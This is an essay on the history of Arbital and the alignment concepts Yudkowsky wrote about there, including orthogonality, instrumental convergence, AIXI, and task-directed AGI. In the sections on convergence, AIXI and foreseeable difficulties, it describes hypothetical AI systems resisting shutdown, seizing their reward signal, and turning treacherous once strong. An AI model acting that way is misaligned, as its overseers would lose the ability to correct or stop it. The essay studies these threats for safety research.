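# Arbital and the first long write-ups of AI alignment concepts, 2015 to 2017

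## What Arbital was and why it was started

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, part wiki and part discussion platform. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, started it in January 2015, and it ended in 2017. Their main subject was AI safety, particularly AI alignment, which is the problem of building an artificial intelligence that does what its makers intend, even when it is far more capable than they are.

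Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages. The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded, credits him with an estimated quarter of a million words, mostly on alignment, in its 2025 announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. That is roughly the length of three ordinary non-fiction books. The team's companion post, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, lists Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the other contributors, who wrote mostly about alignment or mathematics.

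### The founding

Yudkowsky first took the idea to Andreev around the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organize knowledge online, found that nearly all of them were dead, and turned him down. He changed his mind in January 2015, when he still had no startup idea he liked better. He trusted Yudkowsky's record, and at worst he would have built a tool useful to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code.

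Arbital's alpha version opened at the end of 2015. Its launch post, *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds* (2015), named the first domain as "Value Alignment Theory", Yudkowsky's name for the field at the time. The first users were to be researchers from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and similar organizations. Anyone could use the platform for other things, but alignment was the only topic the team promised to support.

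A few months later, a visitor might not have guessed that Arbital was started to help with AI safety. In Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn*, the team added mathematics as a second supported domain. By August 2016, the site's description of itself, begun by Andreev (2015) in *Arbital*, presented it as a platform for intuitive math explanations. It listed physics, economics and e-sports as future subjects, but not AI safety. The founders thought that a site only about AI safety, written mostly by one author, would never come into general use, and that few people would then accept what it taught. In 2017, Andreev wrote in the comments to *What’s up with Arbital?* that he was still working on the platform for the same reason as in 2015, that it would help with existential risk.

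### Alignment writing in 2014 and 2015

Someone who wanted to learn about alignment in those years had three main places to look. The oldest was LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had introduced many of the ideas in long sequences of blog posts and other people had argued over them. But by 2015, according to the EA Forum's article on LessWrong's history, activity on the site was a fraction of its peak.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gathered the arguments into one book and brought them to a much wider audience. MIRI was publishing technical papers for a small number of specialists, and these relied heavily on logic and decision theory. *Timeline of AI safety* dates a general shift towards technical work to around the same time, along with the launch of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a specialist forum for that work. "Concrete Problems in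 AI Safety", which did the most to put such questions in the terms of mainstream machine learning, did not come out until 2016.

None of these was a good place to look up a single idea. For example, *General purpose intelligence*, a LessWrong essay on whether a highly intelligent system could have any goal whatever, has to narrow that thesis before its argument can start. It excludes goals so long that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material, and goals that an agent would need five years to check. The next author who needed the same thesis would have to find the essay and point readers to the right paragraph, or narrow the thesis again.

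### What a wiki of single concepts could add

Yudkowsky made the case for a new format in Arbital's *Solving online explanations*. He wrote that he had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was fifteen, and that neither long essays nor linked blog posts were adequate. Anyone can look up the population of Melbourne on Wikipedia, he argued, but the site is much less helpful to an ordinary reader trying to follow the equations of Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence). An explanation written for a programmer is too hard for a high-school student, and one that suits the student is too slow for a mathematician. Wikipedia cannot add a version for each of them, because its readers find pages by searching for the obvious name, and many near-duplicates would make the site hard to navigate.

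Wikipedia's rules were a further obstacle. Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia* points out that Wikipedia's editors delete topics they do not consider notable and do not allow original research. Alignment theory in 2015 was nearly all original research on topics that few people had heard of, so Wikipedia would not have accepted most of what Yudkowsky wanted to write.

Arbital's solution was to use short pages. *More about Arbital* describes a scheme in which most pages teach one or two things, and the software arranges them in a sequence based on what the reader already knows. Readers of the AI safety pages who could follow mathematical notation would get the technical detail, and other readers would get an explanation in words. A page could be very narrow. For example, "Almost all real-world domains are rich", listed in Arbital's index, makes the single point that there are a great many ways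 to accomplish anything in the real world.

Free-standing pages suited a field still settling its vocabulary. An author could define a term once and link to it, and a critic would know which page to argue against. But the writer had to guess what the reader of each page had already read, whereas an essayist knows what the reader has read so far.

### The five-part plan

Explanation was only the first stage. By the summer of 2015 Andreev had a grasp of the whole plan, which he lists as five problems, to be solved roughly in order but with some overlap:

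1. Explanations. Arbital would be a better Wikipedia, with each page explaining a specific concept where a Wikipedia page lists facts.
2. Debate. Readers would comment on wiki pages and blog posts, and the discussion of a question would stay in one place.
3. Notifications. Readers would hear about replies and new articles, and authors about comments and proposed edits.
4. Rating. The system would have to work out which pages and comments were good, and resist people trying to inflate their own. Solve that well, the founders thought, and Arbital could replace review sites such as Yelp.
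5. Karma. Users would earn a standing that determined what they could do on the site. One open question was how far a good reputation in mathematics should count in, say, art.

The debate stage was the larger ambition. Yudkowsky hoped that people would need to have an argument only once, because Arbital would record all its branches in one place and give some indication of who believed what. People would then "just check Arbital" for the state of a dispute, as they check Wikipedia for a population figure. Later in 2015 he wrote a 55-page document on the design. At the alpha launch, the team estimated it had built about 20% of the features it wanted.

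### The ideas behind the alignment pages

The alignment pages rely on a few ideas that were already current when Arbital began. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and act across about as many domains as people can, or more. An AGI could learn chess, bookkeeping and chip design. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was not an AGI because it could only play chess.

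A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, the stock example in this literature, the number might be how many paperclips exist. An expected-utility maximizer picks the course of action with the highest average score, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximizes E[U | π]. If one plan yields 100 paperclips for certain and another gives an even chance of 300 or none, the maximizer takes the second, which averages 150. Other differences between the plans affect the choice only if they change these averages.

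Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent agent could care about nothing but paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues for this with a thought experiment. If aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. Which policy leads to how many paperclips is a factual question, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer it just as well.

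Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form says that an agent with such a goal exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form says that the agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Neither form covers goals that are impossible to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. Yudkowsky also answers the suggestion that a clever machine would reflect on its goal and drop it. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and is against them now. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to change its goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

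*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay by someone who thinks the thesis may be right and still worries about AI risk, objects to treating it as settled. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the thesis. Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding what is right would move any sufficiently intelligent mind to do it. Yudkowsky replies that people who believe this should explain what the paperclip maximizer would be worse at. If it can predict human moral judgements perfectly and still build whatever it likes, refusing to call it "intelligent" does not make it less powerful. That seems a good reply to an argument over definitions, but it does not prove the strong form of the thesis, which Yudkowsky himself presents as a claim that could turn out false in practice. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it gives no probability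 that a real research project would end up with a bad one.

The companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want many of the same things along the way. AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence* gives the example of people who want quite different things from life but still converge on making money or going to college. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* opens with a vast structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. A visitor who didn't know what the structure was for would still conclude that somebody built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with almost any purpose. For AI systems, the usual candidates for these shared goals are acquiring resources, which the researcher Steve Omohundro had proposed earlier, and not being switched off.

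Yudkowsky also sketches a test for convergence. It takes all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language, treats them as utility functions, and keeps the ones that an agent could feasibly compute and pursue. If the best findable policy for at least 90% of them falls within some class of strategies, that class is convergent. Nobody can run this test, and he says the 90% is arbitrary, so it mainly clarifies what a claim of convergence means. A convergent strategy has to be part of the best policy an agent can find for most of these goals, not just better than doing nothing. For example, trading with people and respecting their property would get a paperclip maximizer some paperclips, but if seizing everything would get it more, respect for property is not convergent.

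The claim covers most goals by default and allows exceptions. An agent can fit it without a separate drive for resources, just as people buy airline tickets without loving to buy them. Designers might also build a system without the tendency, but they would have to do so deliberately. In 2016, Yudkowsky thought machine learning was still well short of the level at which the tendency should begin to appear.

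Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied terms for the kinds of system people might build. An oracle answers questions, such as which compound would block a virus. A genie carries out a command, such as synthesizing a thousand doses, and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as keeping humanity healthy, and decides for itself what that requires. Instrumental convergence weakens the genie's apparent safety advantage over the sovereign, which is that its operators see the result of one command before they give another. A genie that maximizes the probability of having made its thousand doses has a use for more resources and a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes.

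## How Arbital's alignment pages were written and organized

Arbital called its subject areas "domains", and Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015) was the front page of the alignment domain. He began it in March 2015 and last revised it in January 2017. The short page defines the field, explains why he preferred the name "alignment", and refers beginners to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because no good introductory article existed. Andreev had built features for teaching and debate that appeared around the text, and the alignment pages used some of these much more than others.

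### The parts of a page

Each page could have a one-line teaser, which Arbital called its "clickbait" and displayed in lists. Nearly all the alignment pages have one. Most explain the idea in a sentence, but a few are jokes. The teaser for corrigibility is "I can't let you do that, Dave", a reference to the computer in the film *2001*.

Authors could also write a summary, which popped up when a reader hovered over a link to the page. The front page's summary repeats the definition of alignment and lists other names for the field. Summaries suited the alignment pages because the pages relied heavily on one another's terms. A reader who came across "corrigibility" on another page could find out what it meant without leaving that page.

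Lenses were tabs that explained the same concept in different ways. In *Arbital features*, Andreev (2015) gives the example of derivatives, which the main page explains with limits and heavy notation and a lens explains with tangents and pictures. A few alignment subjects had a second version of this sort, though most seem to have had only one. For example, Yudkowsky wrote a technical tutorial to go with his page on the ontology identification problem, which is how to tie an agent's goals to its model of the world when nobody knows what that model will look like.

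Requisites recorded what a page presupposed and what it taught. A page on integrals, for instance, would require derivatives. Readers could mark a page as understood, and the software used these marks when checking whether they were ready for another page. The mathematics pages on Bayes' rule used this system to build reading paths. The system was less useful for the alignment pages, and *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* notes that they had no set reading order. Yudkowsky drafted advice for the front page, but left it in hidden text. It told readers to start with Arbital's introductions to probability and decision theory and then, if they had time, read a standard AI textbook. A visitor called Adnll asked in the comments whether to begin with Bostrom's book or with "The AI-Foom Debate", an older exchange about how suddenly AI might become powerful.

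A red link led to a page that nobody had written yet. The front page appears to have had at least two, one for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yudkowsky credits with the phrase "value alignment problem", and one for the question of how rapidly an AI might gain in capability. The second was a large gap, since Yudkowsky describes that question on the same page as much debated.

Arbital also had labels for incomplete pages. A "seed" was an outline for other authors, and a "stub" gave a very brief overview. Better pages were rated C-Class, B-Class or A-Class, from lowest to highest. Some alignment pages were plainly drafts. In Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, the "Examples" section contains only the author's note to pick three cases.

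Likes and votes served different purposes. A like meant that a page achieved its purpose well, and it moved the page up in search results and earned the author karma. Andreev's example was a long, well-sourced post arguing that humans do not cause global warming, which would deserve a like even from a reader who rejected the conclusion. Yudkowsky's "The rocket alignment problem" is second in Arbital's list of pages by likes, behind the page describing Arbital itself. Most of the pages just below it are about mathematics.

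Readers voted on a claim, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", by giving it a probability. They voted on a proposal, such as whether countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin, by marking how much they approved. All votes were public and showed who had cast them. Voting was the start of the debate stage of the founders' plan, but it suited the alignment pages poorly because most of them define a concept, and a definition has no probability. "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties" is an exception, and says that readers should rate their approval of the practice as a policy. Other claims were single sentences, such as Eric Rogstad's claim that an off-Earth colony would be about as useful against AI risk as a warm scarf.

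### The tree of pages

Arbital's pages formed a hierarchy. A child page was supposed to be an essential part of its parent, as a chapter is of a textbook. Tags marked looser connections. A review of the textbook, for example, would carry the book's tag but not be its child. A page could have several parents. One alignment page is about a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It belongs under "Oracle", because the system answers questions, and under "Boxed AI", because the system has so little contact with the world.

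The index for Arbital's *AI alignment* lists more than a hundred pages. One large branch sorts the kinds of AGI that people might build, including task-directed AGI and mild optimization. Corrigibility has its own branch. Edge instantiation appears among the problems of specifying what an AI should value, and pivotal acts appear under the question of how humanity could achieve most of its potential. Another branch covers how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself, and the "Advanced safety" branch contains the pages on method.

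Arbital's page hierarchy was hard to take in as a whole. Its *List* of value-alignment subjects, a long hand-made outline, led to an argument in the comments. The first commenter, evidently Andreev because a later commenter addresses him by name, wrote that such pages should ideally not exist, because they meant "that the hierarchy feature failed". The person who wrote the list replied that readers would often still need someone to walk them through the hierarchy in English. He had put this list together during a research retreat, as an alternative to just dumping the information, and thought he might turn the entries into pages. Another participant said that the list was helpful and asked, "Alexei, does your theory think I shouldn't be?" The reply was that something like the list should exist, but that Arbital ought to generate it automatically, and that "we are stuck doing it manually"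 until it could.

I think both sides were partly right. A program can list every child of every page, but it takes a person to choose the ten a newcomer should read. A list made by hand goes out of date, though, and by 2017 the front page carried a warning that this one had.

### Who wrote them

Arbital's list of pages by tag includes 16 that appear to be open problems in alignment, among them the shutdown problem, low impact and mild optimization. The list credits Yudkowsky with 15 and Nate Soares with one, "Corrigibility". The mathematics pages had a much wider mix of authors. Soares wrote many of those on logarithms and probability, and volunteers such as Patrick Stevens and Adele Lopez covered algebra. Anyone could propose edits to the mathematics pages.

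Some of the writing came from elsewhere. Soares's "Nate's ruminations" is openly a mirror of posts on a blog. Paul Christiano had an Arbital page called "Paul Christiano's AI control blog", described as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems", and the site credits him with such texts as "Optimization and goals", "Modeling AI control with humans" and "Handling errors with arguments". These are probably copies from his blog, since they read more like blog posts than encyclopedia entries. One opens by referring to "my recent proposal", and another with "I've been trying to build an aligned AI". Arbital's lists do not mark which texts, if any, he wrote for the site.

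Arbital's alignment domain was closer to a reference book by Yudkowsky, with a few guest contributors, than to a wiki. This made the vocabulary unusually consistent, but it also meant that few other people were in a position to notice when a page relied on an assumption only he made.

### The AI safety mindset

Yudkowsky's draft outline for the front page lists a generalized security mindset and foreseeable difficulties under the heading "advocated methodology". The first corresponds to the page "AI safety mindset", which advises readers to ask how a design could go wrong instead of imagining it going right.

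One argument for this is that alignment may be more like rocketry than like ordinary engineering. A 2016 reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Econlib, argued that the main difficulty in launching a rocket is keeping it from exploding, not assembling enough fuel. A rocket undergoes far more extreme stresses and temperature changes than a bridge does. With AI, the corresponding stress would come from a powerful search for ways to achieve a goal. A small mistake in the goal might make no difference to what a weak system does but determine everything a strong one does. This is only an analogy, and how much it supports the argument depends on how hard future systems will pursue their goals.

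A second argument, from human psychology, is that people automatically search for options they would like. Someone asked how a machine might produce smiles will think of jokes and good news, but is unlikely to think of tiny molecular smiley faces. A designer who pictures the plan working is therefore considering only the cases where it does work, and has to search for the bad cases on purpose.

Several child pages turn the mindset into working rules:

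- "Show me what you've broken" asks newcomers to prove their competence by finding demonstrable flaws in proposals, as people do in computer security.
- "Flag the load-bearing premises" is about replies to objections. Suppose a critic says that an AI will resist being switched off, and the designer answers that it won't know about the switch. The whole plan now depends on the AI's ignorance, and the designer should say so.
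- "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" warns about systems that work often enough for people to relax, like a robotic car that steers perfectly until the day it drives off a cliff.
- "Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing" prefers an AI that computes the right action, or that does no computing at all in a dangerous area, to one that its makers have to stop from succeeding.

The obvious risk is that a determined critic can find something wrong with any design. Arbital's page "Safe but useless" also covered the opposite failure, an AI so restricted that nobody can do anything interesting with it.

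### Unbounded analysis

Unbounded analysis means asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on a real computer. Chess is the standard example. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every legal line of play to the end. The search is finite, because the rules bring a game to a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no physical computer could finish it. Shannon then described methods a real machine could use to play imperfectly.

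His impossible program was still useful because it showed that people lacked only the computing power to build a chess machine, and it gave later programmers something definite to approximate. Arbital's "Diamond maximizer" problem is to design an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and a complicated world. Nobody could write down even an impossible program for this, because nobody knew how to make the agent's goal refer to actual diamond whatever model of the world it came to have. Faster computers would not help with that. The argument for the method is that it separates a shortage of computing power from not knowing what program to write.

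The domain's main example of an unbounded agent is AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. As Yudkowsky (2015) describes it, AIXI receives percepts and rewards and sends out actions, all encoded as integers. It works as follows:

1. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to percepts and rewards.
2. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start. In the usual formulation, a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1024 of its weight.
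3. It revises these weights in light of what it has observed.
4. It chooses the next action with the highest expected reward up to some time horizon, assuming that its future selves will choose in the same way.

A variant, AIXI-tl, considers only hypotheses shorter than length *l* that it can compute within time *t*. It could run on a finite computer, though an impossibly large one.

Nobody will ever run AIXI, but we can still work out some of what it would do. By definition, it maximizes only its reward signal, so it would take and keep control of that signal if it could, regardless of what its makers meant the reward to represent. This is a reason to worry about any real system that resembles AIXI in this respect.

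Assuming unlimited computing power can also mislead. AIXI sits outside its environment, and only percepts and actions cross the boundary. A real computer is part of the world it acts on, and can be dropped, rewired or copied. Yudkowsky treated this as a separate research problem, the Cartesian boundary problem. Unlimited computing power also makes some bad solutions look good. For example, an agent could check its successor by simulating it exactly, but the agent would have to be larger than the successor. Every generation would then be weaker than the one before, so this approach can't explain how machines could improve themselves.

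### Placeholders and guarded terms

Yudkowsky chose his terms carefully. On the front page he objects to "control problem" because it sounds as though the rocket is already pointing in a bad direction and someone has to wrestle with it. He objects to "AI safety" because he wants people to think of alignment as part of building an AI, just as engineers treat staying up as part of what it means to build a bridge and have no separate theory of "bridge safety".

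Some of his terms are deliberate placeholders. "Value" stands for whatever the speaker ultimately wants for the future of intelligent life, and "beneficial" works similarly. This lets a utilitarian and a Catholic discuss how to get an AI to pursue value without first agreeing on what is valuable, but two people can also agree on a sentence about value and mean quite different things by it.

Guarded terms have the opposite purpose. A definition is guarded when at least one side in a discussion expects other people to want to stretch it, so readers are asked to leave it as it is. People usually want to stretch a term because it is important. If "pivotal act" (Arbital's best-known guarded term) names the thing that matters most, people will want their own project to count as one. Once the term covers every useful project, nobody can use it to ask which projects would be enough. This is a good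 reason to keep the definition narrow, but the request works only on people who have read the page and accept its author's right to set the meaning.

### Foreseeing difficulties

The methodology of foreseeable difficulties is the easiest of the domain's methods to dispute, because it asks researchers to work on problems that no existing system has. The argument for it starts from what Arbital called context change, where an AI behaves well until it reaches some level of ability and then behaves worse. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says that people would now call this misgeneralization.

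While the machine that produces smiles is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and it passes every test. Later it becomes able to make the molecular smiley faces, which score higher. It was not deceiving anyone during the tests, because it had not yet considered this option, so inspecting its reasoning then would have revealed no bad intention. If such cases exist, observation alone will miss them, and someone has to anticipate them.

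The page supports this with Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. The author says a purely experimental approach will be fatal if even one of the proposed treacherous turns is real. That conclusion is too strong, since an early failure might be small enough to survive and learn from. The argument does show that experiments are not enough if the first clear failure could be fatal.

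The Arbital page's author found no real arguments against the practice in the literature, but expected somebody to call it too pessimistic, or so cut off from reality that it would produce only bad ideas. The author began the reply with "look, dammit, people actually are way too optimistic", and promised three prestigious examples but never filled them in. The author then proposed getting enough academics to agree on a few really obvious difficulties, so that anyone who claimed alignment would be easy would have to explain why the consensus was wrong or lose respect.

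This does not answer the objection. Experts could be far too optimistic, and the people correcting them could still be worrying about the wrong problems. A consensus formed before anyone has a system to test could also make a mistaken worry harder to abandon.

A reader made a better objection in the comments, that most critics doubt particular problems rather than foresight in general. These critics say "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it", often because nobody has modelled the problem explicitly. The reader's example was self-referential reasoning (an AI's reasoning about itself), which MIRI was studying at the time. Nobody had described a level of capability at which our failure to understand such reasoning would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would help show that the problem was critical and help determine what the problem was.

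Another page in the domain contains almost the same request, that anyone proposing a difficulty state what kind of AI, or what threshold of intelligence, would first produce it. This is easy for the smile machine, because the trouble starts when it can make something that counts as a smile without a person. The reader complained that no one had done this for self-referential reasoning.

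## Task-directed AGI, a system that carries out bounded jobs

Yudkowsky suspected that the first AGIs should be closer to Bostrom's genie than to his sovereign. His Arbital page *Task-directed AGI* defines such a system as an AGI intended to follow a series of human orders, each limited in scope. An order is limited if it can be carried out with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Vaccinating every child in a town is a limited job because it ends once they are all vaccinated, whereas making the town as healthy as possible has no end point, since a little more effort would always make it a little healthier.

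Yudkowsky thought that building a task-directed AGI instead of a sovereign might reduce the alignment problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The AI would still have to be powerful enough for a pivotal act, an action big enough to change humanity's long-term future.

### Why it might be easier to make safe

A task AGI can consult its user. If it is told to clear a warehouse and finds a crate of old paintings, it can ask whether they are rubbish, whereas a sovereign would decide for itself. But the AI can ask only if it notices that the order is ambiguous, and an AI that confidently misreads the order won't notice. A child page on querying also mentions the difficulty of choosing what to ask about and of keeping the AI from manipulating the person who answers.

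The makers of a task AGI can also limit its abilities. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas a task AGI needs only enough ability for the jobs it receives. In *Limited AGI*, last revised in February 2017, Yudkowsky describes the aim as an AI that never runs a dangerous search, so that nobody has to ensure the search returns the right answer. He expected this to be harder than it looks. Seeking greater ability is instrumentally convergent, so designers would have to prevent it in many parts of the system. An AI can also often derive a missing skill from more general ones, so an AI that nobody had taught chemistry might work it out from physics.

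Another advantage is that the jobs end, so once the AI finishes, it has no further use for resources and no reason to keep acting. This holds only if the AI does not rate a finished job more highly the more effort it puts in.

A single job may also be easier to describe than everything people care about. An AI told to cure cancer has to know that killing the patients is not a cure and avoid many other side effects, but it does not need a complete account of what makes a life or a society good. This helps only if the users can think of a job that is both valuable and large enough to matter.

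In comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky was fairly confident that a sovereign, an AI that decides by itself what is good in the long term, would be a lot harder to build than an AI that takes short-term objectives from people, describes its plans for them to check and tries to avoid unnecessary side effects. He put the chance of this at more than 50%. He allowed that nearly all the difficulty might instead lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, and in keeping it that way when it modifies itself. Both designs need that, so the sovereign would then be only about 1% harder to build.

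### What it costs

According to Yudkowsky, the obvious disadvantage is moral hazard. The people who give the orders may be tempted to use the AI for themselves. Users of a task AGI face this temptation for as long as they use the system, and each successful order could leave them more powerful, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have special power over other people. An AI that makes a medicine on request and then stops could make a poison in the same way. The definition of a task AGI does not specify who its users should be or who could overrule them, which leaves a large part of the safety problem to politics.

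Paul Christiano raised another drawback in the comments. A task AGI needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision, and he expected this to quickly become impractical. The people making those decisions would want help from other AI systems, which would also need decisions from people, so the demand for human effort could grow exponentially. His alternative, act-based agents, would mostly replace the person with a prediction of what that person would say.

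Christiano defended this with a thought experiment. He imagined a task AGI that is safe when its users supervise it, and a second version that consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what they would say. He argued that the second version could fail catastrophically only if the original could, or if it made a bad prediction. If the users behave sensibly, he added, the bad prediction would have to be an obvious mistake, because a system with any grasp of its users should predict that they will not give orders that lead to their own deaths.

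On 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky (2015) replied that he mostly agreed with the first claim, but doubted that the AIs worth building would predict people that well. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The guess is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but the person can easily see that it is wrong.

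Small errors could also add up. Suppose a person would make an important remark about once in a hundred rounds of orders. In any one round, the best guess is that the person won't make it, but a system that guessed this every time would leave the remark out altogether. The dispute depends on how well an early AGI could predict its users, and neither man had a system to test this on.

### Three subtypes

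Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of task AGI, each of which gives up some ability:

- An oracle, which Bostrom listed alongside genies, is on Arbital a task AGI whose jobs are all answers, possibly to a restricted set of questions. Its designers would still need a utility function that gives it no wish to leave its box or to influence its programmers.
- A known-algorithm AI modifies itself very little or not at all, so its makers mostly know how it works, and what they know stays true. The price is less freedom in giving it orders. Yudkowsky, in *Task identification problem*, notes that the makers might have to work with whatever way of representing tasks the AI already has. They might then have to teach it each task from labelled examples, because they could not simply explain the task in words.
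- A behaviorist genie does not model human minds, or models them only in very limited ways. It may still understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology. The appeal is that an AI with little understanding of people would be badly placed to manipulate them. But as Arbital's page on the subtype admits, this is a very severe restriction. An AI that cannot study minds, including its programmers' and its own, loses several obvious ways of learning what people value.

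### From "genie" to "task AGI"

The page began under Bostrom's term, "genie". The oldest wording in LessWrong's copy of the revision history defined a genie as an AI that relied mainly on people's ability to find short-term strategies with good long-term results. The revisions in that copy are undated, but Christiano quoted this wording in the thread that contains Yudkowsky's comment of 31 December 2015, so the page must be at least that old.

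Yudkowsky then rewrote the definition around orders of limited scope, at first calling the system a "task-based AGI or 'genie'". He later replaced "Genie" with "Task AGI" in most of the text. A related page he began in March 2016 has "Task-based AGI" in its title and mentions "Genie" as Bostrom's term. "Sovereign" was also becoming less common, and by February 2017 the page "Limited AGI" contrasted a task AGI with an "Autonomous AGI".

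The revisions also removed one of two arguments against pursuing genies. An early version gave both moral hazard and the worry that the reduced difficulty "might be merely illusory", but the final text gives only moral hazard. The dropped worry is much the same as the 1% case that Yudkowsky allowed for in the comments, so the finished page presents the idea with fewer doubts than he had expressed.

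### Sovereigns first

Yudkowsky thought sovereigns might be impossibly hard to build, but he advised researchers to think about them before thinking about task AGIs. In his experience, people faced many of the important problems in alignment only when they imagined an AI acting alone in pursuit of long-term goals. Someone who starts with a task AGI may dismiss a problem too early. For example, an AI that improves itself might lose its original goal, but a designer picturing a machine that paints cars may assume it will never need to improve itself, and so ignore the problem.

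He would list every problem that a sovereign raises, then check whether a particular design for a task AGI made each one easier. Designers might have to describe only one job instead of all of human value, but keeping the AI's goals stable while it modifies itself might be as hard as before.

This is a sensible precaution against wishful thinking. But a researcher who worked only from a list of sovereign problems could miss difficulties that belong mainly to task AGIs, including the continuing moral hazard and the question of when to consult the user.

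### The broomstick and the cauldron

It is surprisingly hard to give an AI a bounded goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal or subgoal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The phrase "as fully as possible" makes this definition demanding, because a goal does not qualify if modest effort would achieve a good result but further effort would improve on it.

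Making as many paperclips as possible plainly fails this test. The page's subtler example comes from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Suppose that Mickey set a deadline of 1pm, and that the broomstick has this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and U = 0 otherwise.

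This task looks bounded. The cauldron takes up a small part of space, the goal concerns only events before 1pm, and the highest possible score is 1, which the broomstick reaches as soon as the cauldron is 90% full.

But the broomstick maximizes expected utility, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches exactly 1. The page cites Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should not be completely certain about matters of fact. The broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or a memory error might have given it a false record of the water level.

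Suppose it is 99.9% sure after three buckets, and that a fourth would make it 99.99% sure. The fourth bucket improves its expected score, and so does a fifth. There can be an endless series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each taking more effort than the one before, for which

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

The broomstick therefore works as hard as it can and floods the workshop, even though a flooded workshop scores no higher than a dry one with a full cauldron.

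The page proposes changing how the broomstick chooses a policy while leaving its utility function alone. A policy is acceptable if E[U | π] ≥ 0.95. Three buckets are enough to meet this threshold, so the broomstick has no reason to prefer a policy with four. Yudkowsky thought this made the goal a proper task, but he qualified the claim with "we think" and "so far as we know".

The new rule does not make the broomstick safe. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability, so the rule permits a flood, though it does not require one. It also permits the broomstick to destroy the world after 1pm. To exclude such plans, the broomstick's makers would need other safeguards, such as a penalty for large side effects (low impact) or a design that does not try too hard (mild optimization).

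The parts of an AI need bounded goals too. A broomstick with a bounded goal might have a component whose job is to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". There may always be a slightly better arrangement to find, so the component's goal is open-ended even though the broomstick's is not. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore uses "taskishness" to describe the whole system, which should try to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization. This is a much stronger requirement than giving the AI a sensible order, and someone would have to check that every part meets it.

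A reader complained in the comments that the name was confusing. The reader and a colleague called Jessica had both first taken "task AI" to mean a system that does not act on its own. The name also sounded like Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI", a system that provides information and leaves people to act on it. The page described an "optionally autonomous satisficing agent", but the reader had no better name to suggest.

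The complaint was fair, because a task AGI could work alone for years on a large enough job, as long as the job was bounded. Yudkowsky's wording added to the confusion, because he had originally defined genies by their reliance on human judgement and kept contrasting them with a sovereign that "acts autonomously".

### The open subproblems of March 2016

By early 2016, MIRI had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task AGI. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) listed problems he thought might be ready for this work. Progress could come from finding examples in existing machine learning, from a toy model that surprised experienced researchers, or from mathematical analysis of an agent with unlimited computing power.

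His test case was an AI that people could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should not paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car. It should not substitute cheaper white paint on the grounds that it looks pink under pink light. It should not run people over or use poisonous paint, and it should ask before it develops new technology. It also needs an abort button that stops any nanomachines it has built, since switching off only the AI would leave them running.

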